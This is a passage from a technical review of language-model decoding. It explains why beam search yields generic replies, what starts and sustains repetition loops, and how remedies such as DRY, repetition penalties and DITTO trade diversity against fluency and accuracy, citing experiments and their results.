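The developers compared beam widths only after adopting the 20-token minimum and blocking repeated three-token sequences. Judges preferred a width of 10 to greedy search by 55% to 45%, and to a width of 30 by 58% to 42%. They split evenly between a width of 10 and top-k sampling, and favoured sample-and-rank over a width of 10 by 52% to 48%. None of these differences was statistically significant, since significance required a split of about 60% to 40%. Width may still have a moderate effect, but it is much smaller than the effect of the minimum length.

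The size of the benefit from longer replies is less certain. Judges may take length as a sign of interest, and the comparison with Meena set long replies against short ones, since Meena's averaged only 10.4 tokens. But raising the minimum length from 20 to 40 tokens brought no further gain, so judges did not simply favour the longest reply.

EVA2.0 also had less favourable results with a minimum length, which lowered its consistency rating from 1.00 to 0.92 because the chatbot contradicted itself more often. Gu and colleagues suggest that English and Chinese may need different settings. EVA2.0's raters also looked for contradictions, while BlenderBot's judges chose which chatbot they would rather talk to, so a minimum length could make a chatbot both more engaging and less consistent.

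### Short replies and generic replies

A length rule can make replies longer without making them less generic. In the lists that Li and colleagues published, "I don't know" ranked first even though the scores were per-token averages, so the preference for short replies cannot fully explain why replies are generic.

Wu and colleagues' penalty would not have helped either. Let $s$ be a reply's log-probability and $m$ its length. Suppose the generic reply has the better average and is no longer than the specific one. Then, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

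$$\frac{|s_{\text{specific}}|}{|s_{\text{generic}}|} > \frac{m_{\text{specific}}}{m_{\text{generic}}} \ge \left(\frac{5+m_{\text{specific}}}{5+m_{\text{generic}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The specific reply therefore still has the lower score after the penalty. A large enough reward per token could reverse the order if the specific reply is longer, but no rule based on length alone can change the order of two replies of equal length. A minimum length excludes "I don't know" but allows "I don't know what you are talking about". Even with a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, BlenderBot overused stock phrases.

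Murray and Chiang give a translation example that shows how a wider beam can favour the wrong output for reasons unrelated to length. A model translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. After "a", it divides the probability among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird". After "an", it gives all the probability to "autogyro". Greedy search chooses "a", the more probable first word, and gets a good translation. A wider beam also keeps "an" and selects "an autogyro", because that phrase has the highest overall probability.

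The same can happen in a chatbot. Suppose someone asks "What is your name?" and the most probable first words of the reply are "My" (0.50) and "I" (0.10). Suppose also that both replies below are certain to end after their last word.

| Reply | Calculation | Probability | Per-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 | 0.072 | −0.66 |
| My name is John | 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.05 | 0.020 | −0.78 |

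Greedy search starts with "My" and then has to choose a name. Beam search with a width of 2 also keeps "I" and returns "I don't know", whether it ranks replies by the total or the average. This could explain why Li and colleagues got more varied replies from greedy search. But greedy search doesn't avoid the generic reply when that reply also has the most probable first word, as it often does if that word is "I".

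### Noisy scores and the maximum useful width

Recent work on reasoning models also finds that a wider beam can hurt. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, study beams in which each candidate is a complete reasoning step rather than a token. They assume that a candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One correct candidate has a quality advantage of $\Delta$ over the $n-1$ wrong ones. The highest of many noisy scores is usually one that the noise has raised, and the expected boost for the best wrong candidate is approximately

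$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

When this boost exceeds $\Delta$, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. The largest useful number of candidates is therefore

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their setup, each of $k$ partial solutions has $k$ continuations, so $n = k^2$ and the maximum useful width is $\sqrt{\hat{n}}$, rounded down. A somewhat more accurate score allows a much wider beam. The maximum width is 1, which means no search, when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, 2 when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, and 9 when $\Delta$ is three times $\sigma$.

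They tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 reasoning questions, using two scores. These were the model's own perplexity and a score from a process reward model, a separate network trained to judge whether each step is correct.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Reward model, width 1 | Reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
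| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The wider beam helped all three models when steps were selected using the reward model, but did not noticeably help any of them when steps were selected by perplexity. The apparent declines for Llama and Mistral are uncertain because each is less than twice its standard error.

Noise alone does not fully explain a decline. Under the paper's assumptions, the correct candidate is still more likely to have the top score than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top score is better than choosing at random, however many candidates there are. A wider beam can do worse than a random choice only if the score is systematically biased towards wrong candidates. This is closer to the problem in chatbots, where generic replies get higher probabilities. Averaging out the noise would not remove that bias,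 so a chatbot's maximum useful width probably depends on both the bias and the noise in its scores.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The existing chatbot tests change several things at once. A decisive test would use a single trained chatbot and vary the beam width from 1 (greedy search) to 200, with and without n-gram blocking at every width. It would also compare the raw score with a score that adds a reward per token, retuning the reward at each width to keep the average reply length the same.

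Researchers would then count generic replies, measure distinct-n within conversations and across all of them, and ask people to compare whole conversations. If a wider beam makes replies worse only by shortening them, the harm should disappear when the lengths match. If generic replies score higher for other reasons, their share should keep rising with beam width even when length is held constant. If blocking explains Kulikov and Miller's result, greedy search with blocking should do about as well as their beam of 5.

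Researchers would need about 780 human comparisons for each pair of settings, rather than the 140 used for BlenderBot, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%.

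## What starts a loop and what keeps it going

Blocking repeated phrases can improve a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why it repeats itself. A loop within one reply needs a different explanation from a loop between two speakers, where each reply may be sensible on its own.

### Loops across turns

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. The chatbot was an encoder-decoder model trained on film subtitles, with mutual-information reranking. One conversation opened with "Where are you going?" and "I'm going to the restroom." The first speaker then said "See you later", the second said it back, and they kept repeating it to each other.

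"See you later" is a good answer to "See you later". Each copy of the chatbot took only the other's last turn as input, and the search always gives the same output for the same input, so the exchange could not end. Using mutual information to choose replies may have made this worse, since it can favour replies that repeat the message.

The researchers trained the chatbot further by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that lead to a high reward. Two copies simulated conversations of up to five turns, with five candidate replies at each turn. Every reply earned

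$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3.$$

- $r_1$ rewards replies that are easy to answer. It is high when the original model gives a low probability to eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", as the next turn.
- $r_2$ rewards new information. It is $-\log\cos(h, h')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are the encoder's vectors for two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Saying the same thing twice scores 0, and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.69.
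- $r_3$ rewards coherence. It adds forward and backward scores like those in MMI-bidi, each averaged per token. Without it, the chatbot could earn reward with original nonsense.

Judges then compared the new chatbot with the mutual-information baseline.

| Comparison | New chatbot better | Baseline better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which reply is easier to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
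| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The conversations were clearly better, although the single replies hardly improved. Simulated conversations also lasted longer before a dull or repeated turn, 4.48 turns instead of 3.40, but this measure is less independent of the training because it and the reward both relied on a list of eight dull phrases.

Longer cycles remained. In one, the two speakers kept repeating three lines: "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel." With three lines and two speakers, neither speaker says the same line in two consecutive turns of their own, so $r_2$ does not penalise the cycle. The chatbot's input is also limited to the last two turns, so once a pair of turns recurs, a deterministic search must produce the same continuation. Each speaker repeats a line only after six turns, so judges who read five-turn conversations would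 have seen little of the repetition.

A model with a longer memory could detect such a cycle, but it might not avoid it. Within a single reply, the decoder conditions on everything it has generated so far, and this conditioning keeps the loop going.

### How repetition reinforces itself

Holtzman and colleagues had noticed that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the effect. They repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens up to 100 times each. They then fed these sequences to a language model trained on Wikipedia articles and recorded the probability of every token in every copy.

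After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. Their probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off. This happened even with the random strings, but the probabilities rose faster and further for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy and beam search produce such sentences, so their output is especially prone to loops.

The rise in the probability of another repeat is partly reasonable, since anyone who had read the same sentence five times in a row would expect a sixth copy. But only about 0.02% of sentences in the model's training text repeat the one before, so the model predicts repetition on far less evidence than it should. During generation, that evidence also comes from the model's own earlier choices, so it doesn't show what a person would write.

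A small example shows why a search for the most probable text cannot leave such a loop. Suppose a chatbot has written "I like dogs." once, and its only real choice at the start of each new sentence is whether to repeat that sentence or write something else. Repeating it is always more probable than any single alternative. The last two columns give the chance that sampling has repeated the sentence every time so far. For nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$, assume that the probabilities of the permitted tokens sum to exactly 0.9 until the repeat alone reaches 0.9.

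| Copies so far | Probability of another | Greedy search | Still looping, plain sampling | Still looping, nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Repeats | 40% | 44% |
| 2 | 0.60 | Repeats | 24% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.80 | Repeats | 19% | 26% |
| 4 | 0.92 | Repeats | 18% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.96 | Repeats | 17% | 26% |
| 6 | 0.98 | Repeats | 17% | 26% |

Greedy search repeats the sentence at the first step because that is the most likely choice, and every later copy makes repeating it again even more likely. Beam search can keep an alternative for a while, but the looping candidate loses little log-probability with each copy. Another copy with a probability of 0.98 lowers a candidate's log-probability by 0.02, while a new sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, lowers it by 12.

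With plain sampling, most runs leave the loop, usually at the first or second chance. If the probability of another copy then stays at 0.98, the remaining runs write 49 more copies on average before they stop. With nucleus sampling, a run that doesn't leave the loop early never leaves it.

### When sampling locks

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, work out when sampling can still escape. If $Q_j$ is the probability of completing one more copy after $j$ copies, the chance that a loop with $k$ copies continues for at least $m$ more is

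$$Q_k \times Q_{k+1} \times \cdots \times Q_{k+m-1}.$$

With plain sampling, every factor is below one, but with nucleus sampling and a threshold $p$ above one half, a factor can be exactly one. If the loop's next token has a probability of at least $p$, it is the only one permitted, so the decoder must choose it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. Truncation removes improbable tokens to keep text coherent, but the decoder can leave a loop only by choosing one of those tokens.

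They measured eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, repeating sentences, list items and pieces of code up to 200 times. At $p = 0.9$, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts, depending on the model, stayed locked for the last ten copies. With plain sampling, none did. It took between 5 and 71 copies for half the sentences to lock at every position.

A lower temperature makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before truncation, a token with an original probability of 0.823 reaches the 0.9 threshold.

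However, a loop can ruin an answer without locking. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text such as tables, logs and JSON. With the recommended sampling settings, 59 of 360 outputs from Qwen3-4B looped until they reached the length limit. The number was 53 with the same temperature of 0.6 but no truncation, and 24 at a temperature of 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding numbers were 54, 40 and 0. Low temperature therefore caused more of the looping than truncation did, at least within a limit of 3,000 tokens.

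Most of these loops occur in structured text. With the recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of structured outputs and in none of its prose. This fits the earlier finding that nucleus sampling seldom loops in ordinary passages, since sampling usually breaks the repetition before a loop becomes strong. A table or log has to repeat its layout, so a loop can build on repetition that is already there.

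### Word transitions

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not where the tendency comes from. Zihao Fu and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in the structure of language. They treated text as a chain in which each word depends only on the one before, and defined the inflow of a word $w$ as

$$\text{inflow}(w) = \sum_u P(w \mid u),$$

where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. If "of", "in" and "on" each have a 30% chance of leading to "the", they add 0.9 to its inflow. Text keeps returning to words with high inflow, and each return gives it another chance to take the same path.

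A chain in which each word depends only on the previous one loops under greedy search, because once a word recurs, everything after it must recur too. But the chain's probabilities never change, so the hundredth copy of a sentence would be no more probable than the second. Xu and colleagues found that a sentence becomes more probable as it repeats, so such a chain can't fully explain looping.

A controlled test in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on whether inflow causes even the first repetition. Fu's remedy merges high-inflow pairs of words into single tokens. Li, Lan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with different pairs merged, and measured the share of four-word sequences that repeated within the generated text.

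| Pairs merged | Share of training words | Repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32.6% |
| All high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 28.4% |
| Only those that repeat within a training text | 8.1% | 27.1% |
| An equal number of high-inflow pairs at random | 8.1% | 37.6% |

Merging the repeated pairs worked as well as merging nearly four times as many words, while merging random high-inflow pairs made the results worse. Fu's remedy seems to help by removing repetition from the training text, although even the best version did not help much.

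### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, split each dataset into six parts with equal word counts, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition under greedy search. The models also amplified repetition more than tenfold.

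The sorted parts probably differed in other ways too, since repetitive text may come from particular topics or formats. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the full dataset. During training, the researchers hid 60% of the repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses earlier words. The model still had to predict these phrases but could not use them to predict later words. As a control, the researchers hid the same number of random words.

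| Training on Wikipedia articles | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 0.3% | |

This is strong evidence that loops depend on learning from repeated phrases. Models learn from them because articles keep returning to the same names and topics. When the researchers hid earlier mentions from an ordinary model, it gave these topic words noticeably lower probabilities. A model that cannot reuse earlier words predicts real text worse, which explains the higher perplexity.

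The experiment is weaker evidence that the cause lies in the data rather than the network, because it kept the training text the same and changed only the network's opportunity to learn copying. An account based on copying mechanisms would predict the same result.

Further training can reduce repetition. In greedy output from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 38.5% of four-word sequences were repeats. This fell to 8.9% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, but only to 36.8% after training on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which repeats more. Larger models also repeated less, but the gains shrank as size increased, and a model with 66 billion parameters still repeated a great deal.

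### Copying inside the network

Researchers usually blame loops on the induction head, a part of the attention system that supports copying. It matches the current word to an earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. After "I like dogs. I like", for example, it raises the probability of "dogs". This is useful for names and quotations, but each new copy of a sentence gives the head another match.

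Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that some attention heads fix on the most recent stretch of text during a loop. Their remedy detects this pattern and deletes the repeated stretch from the model's working memory. On prompts designed to cause loops, it reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. This shows that a loop continues only while the model has access to the earlier repetitions. But almost any model would have trouble continuing a loop without that access, so the result is little evidence of which component is responsible or what started the loop.

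In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's open Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for a long list of facts. When asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model got the first 47 mostly right and gave "Volans" for the rest. The researchers ranked the models' internal units by their influence on the looping token, then switched off, reversed or amplified the most promising ones.

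On new random seeds and mostly reworded prompts, the edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. In one model, switching off three of 430,080 neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 outputs. None of five random edits of the same size reduced them as much. These results are direct evidence that particular components can sustain loops.

The neuron edits are not evidence that a single circuit causes loops. The largest of the four models needed edits to 1,062 neurons, and in another model the chosen edit did no better than random ones. The single-neuron edit in the paper's title removed all 13 loops on the prompts used to find it, but on the held-out prompts it only reduced the number of loops from 6 to 4. The ranking of neurons also changed from one loop to the next, even for the same prompt.

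### Loops in reasoning models

Looping has returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it repeated any sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. With greedy search, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

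Some of these models learn from the written reasoning of a larger teacher model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A model that had learned its teacher's probabilities correctly would loop about as often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Harder problems caused more loops, which fits this explanation.

They describe two ways in which such errors start a loop. In the first, the student cannot tell which of $n$ possible next steps is right, but it can always go back or restate a known fact. If the teacher goes back with probability $q$, training on the teacher's text leads the student to give

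$$P(\text{go back}) = q, \qquad P(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-q}{n}.$$

With $q = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back has a probability of 0.3 and the right step only 0.14. Greedy search goes back, arrives at the same choice, and goes back again. Chatbots produce "I don't know" for a similar reason, since the many good replies split the probability and each ends up less likely than the bland one. Here, though, there is only one right step, and the probability is split because the student does not distinguish it from the others.

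Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small Transformer that had to navigate a graph with five branches. With greedy search it reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing a branch at random. A temperature of 1 made the loops much shorter but did not correct what the model had failed to learn. In a version of the task that included some exploration of wrong branches, its routes still averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

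The second route involves much smaller errors. When several next steps are equally good, a trained model slightly prefers some of them, and it tends to prefer the same ones each time it returns to the choice. In the graph task, its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy search always takes the top choice, so this slight bias can produce a loop. When the training examples favoured branches not yet tried, greedy looping disappeared.

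In the graph task, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop. When the researchers made one training example in 1,000 a pure loop, that probability rose towards one as the loop continued. Self-reinforcement is therefore not automatic in a Transformer, and very little looping text may be enough to teach it. This favours the data account of what keeps loops going, although a small model trained on graphs may not behave like a large language model.

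Some reasoning loops never repeat a sentence exactly. When allowed several thousand tokens, the larger Gemma 4 models could use most of them to revise the title of one television episode, with remarks such as "I am looping". Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping, and suspect that the model lacks the fact it needs. Their edits removed much of the exact repetition, but many of the remaining failures became endless self-correction.

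### Comparing models trained on the same text

If repetition in the training data were the only cause of loops, different networks trained on the same text should be equally prone to them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested a simplified version of this idea on 17 existing models. Each model starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most probable next token, with only the latest two tokens as input. The test measures the share of 96 random starts that end with one token repeating forever.

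Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Pythia-160M ended this way from 43% of starts and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, though both are Transformers of similar size. Pythia-410M reached 46%, while Mamba-370M, which is similar in size but has a different design, reached 1%. The patterns in the Pythia and GPT-Neo families held across a wide range of sizes. Models of similar size trained on the same text can therefore still differ on this test. Most of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models arrived at the line-break token, but a line break led to another line break only in Pythia.

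In the census, the most common end token was also among the top 10% by inflow in 12 of 13 models, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When Vera Zúñiga compared each end token with 50 others of similar frequency, only one of the 13 had unusually high inflow.

These results do not refute the experiments on training data. The models also differed in their training procedures, and Pythia was the only family trained on the Pile that showed the pattern. Removing near-duplicates from the Pile made little difference (46% and 43%), but training on the reduced collection repeated much of it, which reintroduced some repetition. Most importantly, a two-token window excludes the long context in which self-reinforcement builds up. In four of six models, the self-repeating end points vanished once the window reached 16 tokens. The census did not examine generated text, so its relation to ordinary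 loops is unknown.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to train several network designs on versions of the same text that cover the same topics but contain more or less repetition, keeping the vocabulary and order the same. They would then count the loops that start under greedy search, and separately measure how fast a sentence's probability rises as the model is forced to repeat it. Another version of the text should preserve how often each word follows another but break up longer repeated phrases.

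If word transitions start loops, that last version should cause as many loops as the original. If repetition in the data is the main cause, every network design should loop less as repetition falls. If the design matters independently of the data, the networks should differ even at the same level of repetition. Switching off induction heads in the trained models would show whether they cause the rise in probability. A combination of causes is most likely, because networks develop copying mechanisms by learning from repetitive text.

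### Remedies and their side effects

N-gram blocking forbids repeated sequences outright, so it can also block a name, a quotation or a line of code that has to recur. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. Accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points on both a general knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems.

A repetition penalty is softer. It usually divides the logit of every token already used by a number such as 1.3, or multiplies the logit by that number if it is negative. A logit of 4 becomes 3.1, which reduces the token's odds by a factor of 2.5. A logit of 20 becomes 15.4, which reduces them by a factor of about 100. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the absolute size of the logits, even though adding 16 to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

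A repetition penalty of 1.3 corrupted ordinary phrases in the output of one Gemma 4 model. "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus", because "that" had appeared earlier. The penalty did more damage to code. In 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, the model ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax, and at one point it replaced the valid command `writeln!` with an invented one, `writable!`. A penalty of 1.15 did not affect the code, but it did not reliably stop loops either.

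Chen and Wang explain that weak penalties fail because subtracting a fixed amount $D$ from the logit of the loop's next token only raises the probability the token needs for a lock. At a nucleus threshold of 0.9, a penalty of 2 raises that probability from 0.9 to about 0.985. After 200 copies, the typical token in their eleven models had a probability above 0.997, enough to lock despite that penalty. A penalty that grows with every copy eventually breaks the loop, but if it counts single words, it also grows for "the" and "and".

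The DRY rule, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises only tokens that would extend a copied passage. If the last $n$ tokens match an earlier passage, the token that followed that passage loses

$$\lambda\,\beta^{\,n-L}$$

from its logit, provided $n$ is at least $L$. With the common settings $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$, a match of 3 tokens costs 1.4 and a match of 8 costs 23. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks end a match and escape the penalty, so that the rule does not damage lists and other formats.

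Weidmann, who invented DRY, and his colleagues compared DRY with the older methods on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of tokens that extended a copied run of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens extending a copied run | distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 0.958 |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% | 0.969 |
| DRY | 6.5% | 0.975 |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% | 0.986 |

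A control that changed logits as often as DRY, but without looking for copied passages, left the rate at 12.1%. Human judges found DRY better than no intervention at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%. DRY did not noticeably reduce the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics.

Chen and Wang found that DRY harmed smaller models more, lowering their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalises repeated sequences of three or more tokens. Both results may be right, since a large model may have more ways to write a correct step. DRY also cut the success rate on requests to repeat a text word for word from over 90% to about 10%.

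DRY can also miss loops made of short lines, because a line break or colon ends every match and keeps the penalty from growing. Chen and Wang tested this by inserting colons into repeated text at different intervals. Of the loops that were locked under nucleus sampling, 61% stayed locked under DRY with six tokens between colons, and 0.2% did with eight. They propose counting how often the same continuation has followed the same 24 tokens, and increasing the penalty with that count. When this method replaced DRY's length rule, mathematical accuracy stayed at its normal level, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped to the length limit.

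Xu and colleagues change the model instead. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes it on sentences repeated many times over, alternating with ordinary training. For each token in the $n$-th copy, the loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1 - |P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}|\bigr),$$

where $P_n$ is the token's probability in that copy and $P_{n-1}$ its probability in the copy before, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is lowest when $P_n = \lambda P_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after, the reverse of self-reinforcement. The results below are for greedy search on Wikipedia text. MAUVE measures how close generated text is to human text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

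| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, both versions | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

Unlikelihood training removed more repetition than DITTO, but Xu, Liu and colleagues found that its text often had little to do with the opening it was meant to continue. DITTO's text was closer to human writing, and human judges preferred it in 65% of comparisons. DITTO was also the only method tested that reversed the rise in probability over forced copies. The size of its benefit is uncertain, because when Li, Lan and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, repeated four-word sequences fell only from 32.6% to 28.3%.

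Antidoom, a newer method from Liquid AI, trains a model to prefer other tokens at the points where loops begin. Lazaridis and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-4B, which had looped on 181 of 400 prompts. After training, the model looped on none of them, but 113 of its new answers to those 181 prompts still reached the length limit without finishing.

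## What diversity costs in fluency and relevance

Penalties strong enough to stop loops can damage ordinary text, and methods that reduce blandness can do similar damage. Most of these methods have a setting, such as a temperature or a penalty weight, and raising it makes replies more varied but eventually nonsensical. A method that produces more varied replies may have improved the chatbot or may only have replaced dull replies with incoherent ones.

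### Why one setting is not enough

Suppose researchers test method A at three temperatures, and methods B and C at one setting each. They measure the diversity of the replies, and judges rate the quality from 1 to 10.

| Method and setting | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A, temperature 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| A, temperature 0.8 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| A, temperature 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 7.2 |
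| C | 3.0 | 7.6 |

Method B has the same quality and diversity as method A at temperature 0.8, so it does not improve the trade-off between them. Comparing B only with A at temperature 1.0 would miss this and show a gain of 1.2 points in quality. Method C does improve the trade-off, because A cannot reach its quality at the same diversity. Many of the chatbot experiments compare only one setting of each method, so they cannot show whether a new method improves the trade-off or only matches the old method at a different setting.

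Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, express the choice between settings as maximising

$$G = Q + \lambda H,$$

where $Q$ is the average human rating of a method's output, $H$ is the entropy of that output, and $\lambda$ is how much diversity matters for the task. In the example, with the diversity column as $H$, the best setting of A is a temperature of 0.5 if $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.8 if $\lambda = 1$, and 1.0 if $\lambda = 2$. A translation system needs a small $\lambda$ and a chatbot a larger one, so the same method can be the best for one and not the other.

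### Sampling methods at equal diversity

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue 48 texts, mostly news, from their first 20 words. They compared temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling with their own new method, at five settings each. Every setting produced ten 30-token continuations of each opening, for a total of 9,600.

Crowdworkers who had passed a test labelled five continuations at a time, from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Zhang and colleagues then compared, in pairs, the texts a worker had labelled together, giving +1 to the one with the higher label and −1 to the other, or 0 to both if they tied. A setting's score is its average over these comparisons, of which there were more than 38,000. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because workers agreed more on which of two texts was better than on the labels. Agreement was still low, about 0.2 on a scale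 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling had similar ratings at the same entropy, except when entropy was low. At low entropy, nucleus sampling was rated higher than top-k, and top-k higher than temperature. Untruncated sampling had the highest entropy and the worst ratings. A chatbot developer who wants varied replies can probably use any of the first three methods, but the choice matters more for one who wants safer, less varied replies.

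The experiment did not include conversations or beam search, so its results do not show where the older chatbots would fall on the curve. Entropy measures only how unpredictable the output is, so a stream of random words would score high.

### Quality rises with probability, then falls

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked the crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations with widely different probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell as log-probability increased further. Over 30 tokens, −58 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.14 per token.

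For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 discussed the team's players sensibly, while one with −14 soon began copying the opening sentence. Zhang and colleagues call this decline in quality at high probability the likelihood trap. For another opening, a less probable continuation, with a log-probability of −229, broke down into garbled names.

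The exact position of the peak is uncertain, because each point on the graph averages only five texts and the usual log-probability varies between openings. But fewer than 0.5% of untruncated samples were more probable than the peak. Sampling therefore rarely produces text in the range where higher probability makes it worse, while beam search favors such text. This explains how a lower temperature can improve samples even though the most probable text is bad.

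If quality rises with probability below the peak, it might help to favour probable texts as wholes. Ordinary temperature sampling does not do this, because it adjusts one token at a time. Suppose a model can write four two-word texts. Two begin with "A" and have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40, and two begin with "B" and have 0.25 each. Both first words have a total of 0.5, so no temperature changes the choice between them. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts, which is a temperature of 0.5 for the whole text, raises the share of "A" to

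$$\frac{0.10^2 + 0.40^2}{0.10^2 + 0.40^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.58.$$

Zhang and colleagues' method, selective sampling, approximates this. It draws complete texts from the model, discards any whose probability is above the peak, and keeps each of the others with a chance that rises with its probability. People rated its output below that of every other method at comparable diversity.

One reason may be the fixed cut-off, which removed almost nothing for some openings and nearly half the samples for others. There is also evidence that a text's total probability doesn't capture everything readers care about. People preferred texts sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to untruncated samples with the same total probability. A text with one absurd word can still reach a given total if its other words are predictable, and a low temperature makes absurd words rarer.

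### Ten replies to each film line

Ippolito and colleagues compared beam search with sampling in dialogue. They trained an encoder-decoder chatbot on film subtitles, gave it 100 film lines, and collected ten replies to each line from every decoding method. Three people judged whether each reply was fluent, adequate and interesting, giving 3,000 judgements per method. Distinct-2 here is calculated over the ten replies to each line, then averaged across all the lines.

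| Method | Fluent | Adequate | Interesting | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reply | 79.5% | 73.2% | 63.6% | |
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 55.0% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 0.87 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 75.8% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 0.80 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 74.5% | 41.8% | 38.7% | 0.80 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 95.0% | 62.1% | 33.6% | 0.45 |
| Iterative beam search | 90.3% | 52.0% | 33.5% | 0.74 |
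| Hamming penalty | 92.3% | 59.9% | 36.6% | 0.37 |
| Clustered beam search | 93.6% | 58.2% | 38.1% | 0.46 |
| 100 top-k samples, ten most probable | 92.2% | 54.8% | 34.7% | 0.68 |
| Beam width 100, ten chosen by clustering | 94.4% | 59.9% | 34.6% | 0.70 |

Across the methods, replies were less fluent and less adequate as diversity increased. Given the line "Look, nobody knows we did it", beam search produced replies such as "I don't know what to say", and sampling at temperature 1.0 produced "It's all right anyone is the right to interfere".

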